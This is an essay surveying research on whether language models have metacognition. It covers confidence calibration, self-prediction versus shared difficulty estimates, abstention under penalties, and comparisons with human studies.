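Steyvers and Peters cite a 2025 study that concluded models lacked essential metacognition in medicine, but a newer paper is titled *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026). The newer paper relies mainly on AUROC, so higher accuracy could account for part of any improvement. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) argues that even a high ratio could reflect a sense of which questions are hard for models in general. None of the studies with human participants includes a model from the second half of 2026.

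The earlier experiments with rewards showed that training can improve both calibration and sensitivity in models. People may have less room to improve. According to Steyvers and Peters, feedback can make people better calibrated, but there is no evidence that it improves their sensitivity. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) studied models trained on two tasks: rating their confidence in a single answer, and choosing which of two questions they are more likely to get right. Steyvers and Peters report that the gains carried over to some new subjects but not from one task to the other. This is odd, because a model that rates single answers well could choose between two questions by comparing its ratings.

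## Whether a model knows its own limits or only what is generally hard

Training can bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy without giving it any knowledge of itself. For example, most people can name the capital of France, but hardly anyone can name the mayor of a small Finnish town in 1937. A model trained on a wide range of text could be 99% sure of the first answer and 3% sure of the second just from knowing which kinds of questions are generally hard.

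Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 100 questions right. Both miss the same 15 hard questions, and each also misses five that the other gets right. If A gives low confidence on the 15 and high confidence on the rest, its AUROC is 0.875, which is higher than any average in Cash and colleagues' comparison. But A is as confident on the five questions that only it misses as on those it gets right, and its confidence predicts B's mistakes exactly as well as its own.

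This is why a claim of self-knowledge needs the cross-model control mentioned earlier: A should predict its own behaviour better than B can.

### Twenty models, one sense of difficulty

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting tested 20 models this way, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, covering general facts, academic subjects, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. Before each model attempted a question, they asked it whether it could answer correctly, yes or no. For the general-facts questions, they removed the Wikipedia passage that normally comes with each one and asked whether the model could answer without it.

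Moran and Whiting first measured how far the models agreed on which questions were hard. Counting matching answers would be misleading, because some models say yes more readily than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but a cautious one says yes to the easiest 40 and a bold one to the easiest 80. They disagree on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model answers by comparing a continuous estimate of difficulty with a threshold. In this example it would be 1, because the cautious model never says yes when the bold one says no.

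On questions about general facts, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models mostly ranked the questions alike but differed in their cutoffs for confidence. The shared factor was weaker for academic subjects and law. In mathematics and programming, the models did not share a single ranking, and their answers violated the statistic's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

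The shared ranking wasn't very accurate either. For general facts, its correlation with how hard the questions actually were for the models was 0.59. This fell to 0.23 among only the questions where the models differed in both confidence and results. For law, the correlation was 0.04 even with every question included.

The next step was to compare the models in pairs. If each model's predictions reflect its own strengths, model A should do better than model B on the questions that A predicts it can answer and B predicts it can't, and worse where the predictions are reversed. Kendall's τ, which measures this, is 1 if differences in confidence always go in the same direction as differences in results, and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.037 for the general facts and 0.025 for the harder mathematics, which is too high to be chance but tiny.

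Even these small values may not reflect any self-knowledge. A model that refuses every question, and predicts that it will, can score well against a competent model without knowing anything about particular questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics one.

They also picked models with mid-range accuracy and confidence, asked each one the yes-or-no question 20 times, and used the share of yeses to predict which of its answers were right. The table compares the AUROC of that prediction with the AUROC of a prediction based on the average confidence of all the models.

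| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | All models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| General facts | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Easier mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

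The whole group's average prediction of whether Claude 3 Haiku will know a fact is more accurate than Haiku's own. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging cancels out individual errors, so the average could be more accurate even if every model had some private knowledge of itself. The pairwise test doesn't have this problem.

The models' written reasoning contained information that their answers left out. A simple program used features of the question and counts of words such as "maybe" and "stuck" in the model's reasoning about its confidence. On the legal questions, the program's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's own answers. The program had an advantage because it was trained on examples marked right or wrong.

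Yes-or-no answers also don't record how confident a model is. Two models that both say yes might be 60% and 95% sure, and the pairwise test would miss the difference. So Moran and Whiting have shown that these models' plain answers reveal almost nothing specific to the model, but not that the models have no such information.

### Does solving the problem first count?

On the easier mathematics, differences in confidence did predict differences in results, even between equally accurate models. But nearly all of this effect came from pairs of a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model, where the median τ was 0.129. Moran and Whiting read what the reasoning models had written and found that many had solved the problem before saying whether they could. They don't count this as metacognition, which they define as judging an ability without using it.

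Song, Lederman and colleagues would presumably agree. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* defines introspection as a process that gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider could run the model on the problem and look at the answer, using about the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues tested models on their own temperature setting and found that a model can appear to introspect under a looser definition but fail to meet this one.

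The stricter definition rules out too much for a comparison with people. People who aren't sure whether they can do a sum will usually try it, and Cash and colleagues' participants rated their confidence after answering. If a model tries a problem, detects that its attempt has gone badly and reports that it can't solve it, it has monitored its own thinking in the ordinary psychological sense, though it hasn't shown that it could have predicted the failure.

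Trying a problem only helps, though, if the model can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Among pairs of reasoning models, where both could try first, differences in confidence didn't significantly predict results. Perhaps models are usually confident in their wrong answers. Or perhaps two reasoning models rarely get different results on problems this easy, which would leave little to predict.

### Models that predict themselves better than others can

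The best evidence that models have some access to themselves comes from asking them to predict what they will say, rather than whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models, for example, what the second letter of their answer would be if they had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". A model that would continue with Togo should say "o". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

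Without extra training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on new types of task.

| Model whose behaviour is to be predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other |
|---|---|---|
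| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, so the advantage can't be because one model is smarter. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, the self-prediction advantage was under one percentage point.

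Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without telling it how it would now behave. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

The researchers suspect that the model silently works out its answer and then reads off the letter. This would explain why it failed to predict details of its longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story. It would also explain how these results can fit with Moran and Whiting's, because a model can know that it will say Togo without knowing whether Togo is correct.

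A 2022 experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, also cited in *Looking Inward*, tested correctness directly. It found some evidence that a model judges its own knowledge better than a second model does when both have trained on the same data. So training may bring out self-knowledge that Moran and Whiting's yes-or-no questions, asked without such training, don't detect.

Training may not always be necessary. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without it on four tasks, including predicting a particular word of their own reply and predicting which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 50. Nearly every model scored above 90% on one task, so that task hardly distinguished them.

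### Two games that don't ask for a report

A model's description of its own mind might come from the descriptions of minds in its training text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this problem by adapting experiments on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees how often a teammate has been right, then decides whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. The aim is for the pair to get as many right as possible. A model that knows its limits should pass its teammate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test. Ackerman measured how closely models followed this pattern with partial correlation, which removed the influence of the question's topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty. For some models, he also removed the influence of the model's own estimate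 of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was 0.3, or 9% of the variation left after the controls. Correctness is a rough guide to the internal signals a model could use, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. When Ackerman measured how widely the model had spread its probability over the possible answers, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5, or about 25% of the remaining variation. Newer models tended to do better.

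The models often followed misleading clues instead. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at answering them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it said before. The researcher tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asks for a different one. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman also told them, in a neutral version, that the answer had been lost. The score is

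(change rate when told it was wrong − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate).

A model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game would score 0.5, about the highest score any model got. Some models might have been picking at random, choosing implausible options or adding noise. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 passed every test meant to rule this out on both question sets where Ackerman could run the tests.

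These results show that models can act on something like confidence, but the results don't fully separate self-knowledge from knowledge of what is generally hard. The controls in the Delegate Game account for what people find hard, but not for what language models find hard. In the Second Chance Game, a model could avoid its earlier answer by avoiding whatever a typical language model would say. Having a second model play with the first one's record would settle both points. No people played either game, so the scores can't be compared with a human average.

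### Explaining a choice of home

*Worth the Weight*, by Cash and Oppenheimer, gave one test of this kind to 436 people and several models. Each chose between homes that differed in six ways, then said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these stated weights with the weights implied by the participants' choices. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate than people, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people.

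This compares models directly with people on a reflective skill, and the newer models did at least as well. But a model that chooses homes roughly as most people would could do well without looking inward, by describing most people's priorities. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training GPT-4o models to weigh features by randomly chosen amounts. The models could still report those amounts, which they couldn't have learned from text about house buyers.

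Psychologists have applied the outside-observer control to people too, and people seem to have privileged access to some of their decisions but not to others. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) reports five studies in which people were more accurate than informed observers about how they had made their choices. But in a much older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, participants had little idea which of the words they had read influenced their later answers. Outsiders made much the same guesses as the participants, and the outsiders' guesses were unrelated to the real influences, according to the essay *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's …*.

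### What a model learns when it trains on its own mistakes

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics excluded from the training.

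Some of the improvement may come from a change of method. Before training, the models wrote their confidence as a number. Afterwards, the researchers read it from the models' internal activity with a small added component. The more interesting result is what the trained confidence followed. Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy, meaning the probability a model gave to the right option, and with consistency:

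consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*,

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts everything on one. Suppose a model puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of the other three. Its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 0.88. Confidence that follows consistency will be high just when it should be at its lowest.

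On arithmetic questions that closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics it hadn't been trained on, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. Its confidence was high on many questions it nearly always got right and on many it nearly always got wrong. When models trained on arithmetic faced medical or scientific questions, their confidence also went from correlating more with accuracy to correlating more with consistency.

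Yax and colleagues describe a model's signal of its own consistency as first-person metacognition and its signal of its accuracy as third-person metacognition. A model can judge its consistency on any question because consistency depends on its present state. To track its accuracy, it has to learn its record on a topic, much as an outside observer would. Only the first-person signal therefore works on every topic, but it can't detect mistakes that the model makes confidently.

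This suggests a limit to the cross-model control. Models trained on much the same text are probably confident about much the same things, so even if each were reading its own internal state, their confidence would look like a shared estimate of difficulty. If a model predicts itself better than other models can, that is good evidence of self-knowledge, but it may still have self-knowledge if it doesn't.

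Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, report more hopeful results from training. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, tested which were best at both answering trivia and indicating whether they knew the answer, and moved the model towards the better copies. They measured how well a model distinguished what it knew from what it didn't, using a version of *d′* in which 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), neither of which had this training. It still knew far fewer answers than they did.

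The improvement carried over to other languages and to invented facts the model had recently learned. Knowing what is generally hard is little help in telling which invented facts a particular model has learned. But the consistency of the model's answers might be enough, because a model that has learned a fact will tend to give the same answer each time. The results therefore support the idea that small models can learn to use information about their own knowledge, but not that they can learn to detect their confident mistakes.

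### People are surest of popular answers

Human confidence has a similar weakness. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. On questions that most people got right, participants were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but on questions that most people got wrong, they were more confident in their wrong answers. Their confidence followed the popular answer, and it tracked correctness only because the popular answer is usually correct.

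The idea came from an odd result in the 1970s, when Koriat asked people to match pairs of words from languages they didn't know with their English meanings, such as "chou" and "mei" with "beautiful" and "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They also had some sense of when they were right, with accuracy rising from 54% at the lowest confidence to 66% at the highest. When he added many pairs that most people match wrongly, people were more confident in the wrong matches. The sound of a word made one meaning feel right, and they had no way of checking whether it was.

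People in these experiments didn't need to know what others would answer. They reach the popular answer faster and choose it more consistently when asked again, and Koriat suggests that these private cues produce their confidence. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 later experiments in which confidence was high on questions that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong, and lower on those in between. Yax and colleagues found much the same U-shape in their models.

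So a model whose confidence is unreliable on popular misconceptions is no worse in that respect than the average person. People might still do better on Moran and Whiting's pairwise test, because they differ more in what they know. A nurse and a lawyer could each predict from their professions alone which questions they would answer better than the other. Models trained on much the same text have fewer such differences.

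## Whether doubt changes what the model does

Even an unreliable sense of doubt can be useful, but only to someone who acts on it. Suppose a model says that it is 55% confident in an answer. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs three, and declining costs nothing. If the 55% is accurate, answering earns on average

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.80 points,

so the model should decline. Answering pays only above 75% confidence, where there are at least three right answers to make up for each wrong one. In general, if a wrong answer costs *λ* points, the threshold is *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

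Over 100 such questions, a model that answered every time would lose about 80 points. It might still answer for several reasons. The model may say 55% but base its decision on a higher internal estimate. Or 55% may be its real estimate, but it never compares that estimate with the penalty. Or a habit of answering, learned in training, may be stronger than a scoring rule in a prompt. In the first case the model misreports its confidence, while in the other two its monitoring works but its control fails.

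### Raising the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models with this kind of bet in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. As the penalty rose, the models became barely more likely to decline, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

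GPT-5-nano, for example, had an average confidence of 51% on very hard academic questions with penalties of ten points or more, although it needed at least 91% to justify answering. Its decisions about whether to answer matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. When the researchers used its stated confidence to decide for it, its average score (scaled for the size of the penalty) rose from −0.688 to −0.004.

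Even with the rule applied, all ten models in the published results for these questions scored below 0, the score a model would get by never answering, so that improvement is less impressive than it looks. Their confidence was good enough to show that they should answer less often, but not to identify which answers were worth giving.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why models answer even when they are unsure. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing never lowers the score. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess.

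A model that often declines may not be following the rule either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions. When the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Moon then told the models how likely a given answer was to be right and asked whether to give it, which required comparing two numbers but no self-knowledge. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037.

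Larger models are better at acting on their doubt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment where models were told to decline four-option questions when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. Moon reports that large models declined more as the threshold rose, and that one model showed evidence of confidence causing the decision. But GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, when it had no reason to decline any, since even a blind guess is right 25% of the time. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Google's Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions at most thresholds under the original prompt. The researchers tried 20 rewordings, and with 13 of them it declined over 80% at the highest threshold, as it should.

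### Loss-averse people and overconfident models

None of those experiments included people, but *MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, gave the same seven tasks to 12 leading models and 460 people. The tasks cover monitoring one's uncertainty, acting on it (by declining, switching strategy or correcting an error) and learning from feedback. The researchers have promised a full paper, but as of early December 2026 they seem to have published only a summary, on Prolific's website. It doesn't describe the tasks individually or give any scores.

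According to the summary, accuracy didn't predict metacognitive ability, and highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. Most models gave usable confidence ratings but didn't act on them sensibly. Only one was well calibrated and bet rationally. People also failed to act on what they knew, but their error was loss aversion, while the models' was overconfidence.

The two failings affect the score differently. In the betting example, someone who minds losing a point twice as much as they like winning one would treat the penalty as six points and answer only when more than 6/7 (about 86%) confident. At 80% confidence they would decline, giving up an average gain of 0.2 points. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right only 55% of the time would answer and lose an average of 0.8 points. Answering was the right choice given its estimate, so the mistake was in monitoring,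 and better control wouldn't have helped.

People's one clear advantage was noticing when a question needs clarifying. Someone who asks how long the flight to Portland takes could mean Oregon or Maine, so a good reply is to ask which. Longer reasoning may make models worse at this. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models identified 77.1% of undetermined questions as undetermined when they answered directly, but only 62.1% when told to reason at the greatest length. Their accuracy on other questions barely changed. Perhaps longer reasoning gives a model more chances to settle on one interpretation and then treat it as given.

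*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, none newer than 2025, with 36 people: 12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100 overall, about the same as the engineers' 66.7, while the median model scored 57.9. On metacognition, even the weakest group of people beat the median model by 18.1%.

Part of that lead may not reflect metacognition. The score averages three things: calibration, listing which facts were needed to solve a problem, and a questionnaire in which test-takers rate their own metacognition. People may rate themselves too favourably on the questionnaire. Their lead in "self-awareness" was larger, at 50.6%, but the comparison with people kept only two of its four tasks. For one of these, recognising one's own writing, the researchers appear to have set people's score at 100% after a pilot test.

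### Taking an answer back

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 questions. On five of the six tasks, the model answered, then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. The main measure is

withdrawal rate for wrong answers − withdrawal rate for right answers.

A model that withdraws half its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 percentage points, while one that withdraws all or none of its answers scores zero.

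Five models, four of them Google's Gemini, kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though all its answers on four of the five tasks were correct. Eight models were selective, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39.4 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 31.6 and Qwen Coder 480B with 31.2.

The ranking can depend on a single answer, because accurate models make few mistakes to withdraw. Sonnet's average includes 93 points on a task about comparing magnitudes, where it got two of 88 questions wrong. If it had kept one of those two answers, it would have fallen from first place to about fourth. Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and selective withdrawal as largely inverted, but reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two measures, which means they were nearly unrelated.

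It is also hard to say what a model should have done when the question states no penalty. A model that is right 95% of the time may be sensible to keep all its answers. The sixth task did have stakes: before answering, a model could go ahead for full credit, ask for a hint and earn at most half, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet went ahead on 98.6% of questions, which Cacioli counts as a failure to regulate itself. But Sonnet was right about nine times in ten, so asking for hints would usually have lowered its score.

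The most worrying result came from six deliberately misleading questions about invented words. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, then kept every answer and bet on it. No people took the test battery, so we don't know whether they would have doubted their answers more.

### Changing one's mind, alone and in company

In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models 130 problems in areas such as medical diagnosis and code review, most with no single right answer. Each model first worked alone, then reviewed its own analysis using three questions, such as which claim it was least sure of. Finally, it revised its first analysis after seeing the views of eight other AI models and a summary of the consensus. Comparing the stages shows how much a model changes through its own review and how much through social pressure.

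Five models revised 37% of their claims when simply asked to review the analysis, and 96% when given the three questions. The researchers take this as a sign that models can revise their views but need prompting. But a model that revises nearly every claim isn't showing good judgment about which ones are weak, and neither was DeepSeek-R1 when it withdrew its correct answers.

For 11 of the models, the researchers also reversed the consensus figures while leaving the other models' arguments unchanged. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely reacted, so they seem to have been weighing the arguments. Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen3-8B reacted much more strongly, which suggests they were following the majority.

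Abtahi and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but not at control, meaning adjusting their strategy and resisting unjustified pressure. Their scores for OpenAI's models don't really support this:

| Model | Evaluation | Control | Social robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 58.6 |
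| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 | 57.2 |

Control rose about as much as evaluation. Social robustness, a separate score for handling other models' opinions well, didn't improve. There is no human baseline here either.

A model can also recognise that evidence counts against a conclusion without changing the conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which new facts can undercut an earlier inference, as when a wet lawn suggests rain until we learn that the sprinkler was on. When a new fact weakened the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly said so 95% of the time, but it correctly answered whether the conclusion still held only 20% of the time. This resembles potemkin understanding, but the model fails to apply its own judgment of the evidence rather than a definition.

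### Telling a model where it is weak

If models act badly because they don't know their weaknesses, telling them what those weaknesses are should help. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured 16 models' accuracy in eight subjects, then gave them tasks they could attempt alone or hand to a tool or a person. The confident failure rate is the share of task parts in a model's weak subjects that the model attempted alone and got wrong.

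| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own scores | 60.0% |
| Its own scores in each subject | 60.5% |
| Its scores and instructions for using them | 51.4% |
| An outside system that enforced limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Knowing their own scores didn't change what the models did, but instructions helped a little. The large drop in the last row is much less surprising, because the model wasn't allowed to attempt some tasks and so couldn't fail them. The model would also have succeeded on 38.7% of the tasks the system handed over, so many handovers were unnecessary. Still, even with helpers that were right only about half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%.

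Wang concludes that the models had partial self-knowledge and didn't use it. The second row supports this, since the models had the information in front of them. The paper's measure of self-knowledge is weaker evidence. It is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it only answers, so it can't be negative and doesn't involve confidence.

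The twenty people in a pilot had a confident failure rate of zero, compared with 38.7% for the best model. But they got nearly everything right in the first experiment, where the best model was right only about half the time. Because they made almost no mistakes, they had no need to hold back, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether they would when they needed to.

Of the tests with people, only MetaLoop had more than a few dozen:

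| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues, MetaLoop | 12 | 460 |
| Li and colleagues, AwarenessBench | 18 | 36 |
| Wang, MIRROR | 16 | 20 (pilot) |
| Cacioli, Monitoring Battery | 20 | None |
| Abtahi and colleagues, MEDLEY-BENCH | 35 | None |

### Do models check their thinking less than people do?

Models could plausibly be worse than people at managing their own thinking. Text shows grammar everywhere and reasoning fairly often, but it rarely shows when people stop, doubt a step or try another approach. Much of this is automatic, so people don't notice it and seldom write it down. They also practise it for years and see the results. On this view, models have some of these skills but don't use them at the right moments, and the gap should narrow because developers have strong reasons to train skills that prevent errors.

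The main evidence for this argument was an early version of a study comparing models' written reasoning with recordings of people thinking aloud. The current version of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) only partly supports it. The researchers collected 1,346 recordings of people working on 30 problems, and 450 pieces of reasoning from 15 open models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 then marked where each of 28 elements of reasoning appeared.

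After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements, including checking steps and judging progress, were more common in the models' reasoning than in people's. People more often showed awareness of the situation and of their own knowledge and abilities. They may also have done more than they said, since people thinking aloud tend to skip familiar steps.

A clearer difference appears when the answer was wrong. These are average scores from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), adjusted for length:

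| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Going back to revise | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Models checked far less when they were wrong than when they were right, while people went back slightly more often. People's wrong attempts also became less coherent and included more comments on what they did or didn't know, whereas models' wrong attempts still read smoothly. A listener could therefore tell more easily that a person was struggling than that a model was. The models' figures may partly reflect which models made the mistakes, since a weak model may both check less and fail more.

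Newer models tended to do better in Ackerman's games, but other tests show no steady progress. In the Monitoring Battery, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its answers, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. On MEDLEY-BENCH, GPT-5.4 had better control than GPT-4.1 but slightly worse monitoring, and Gemma 4 31B scored below the older Gemma 3 27B. These results compare models with each other, so they don't show whether the gap with people has narrowed.

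People often fail to act on doubt, as models do when they report doubt and answer anyway. The students who could study for as long as they needed recalled only half of what they studied. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. We would expect a model to fail this way if it had learned how people talk about doubt without learning what to do about it, but nobody draws that conclusion about people. The failure would support the sceptical argument only if the gap between knowing and doing were larger in models on the same tasks, or of a kind that people don't show.

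Some of the gap in models looks more like a habit than a missing skill. Rewording a prompt was enough to make Gemma 3 decline when it should, and instructions reduced confident failures in MIRROR. The small models that couldn't apply a threshold even when told the probability did lack a skill, but that skill was following a rule rather than self-monitoring. Habitual guessing is a harder explanation to apply to the models that wrote down the right answer to a riddle and then gave another, since they had a better answer available. The sceptic's best evidence from a direct comparison is that people are better at noticing unclear questions, but without MetaLoop's scores it is impossible to say how much better.
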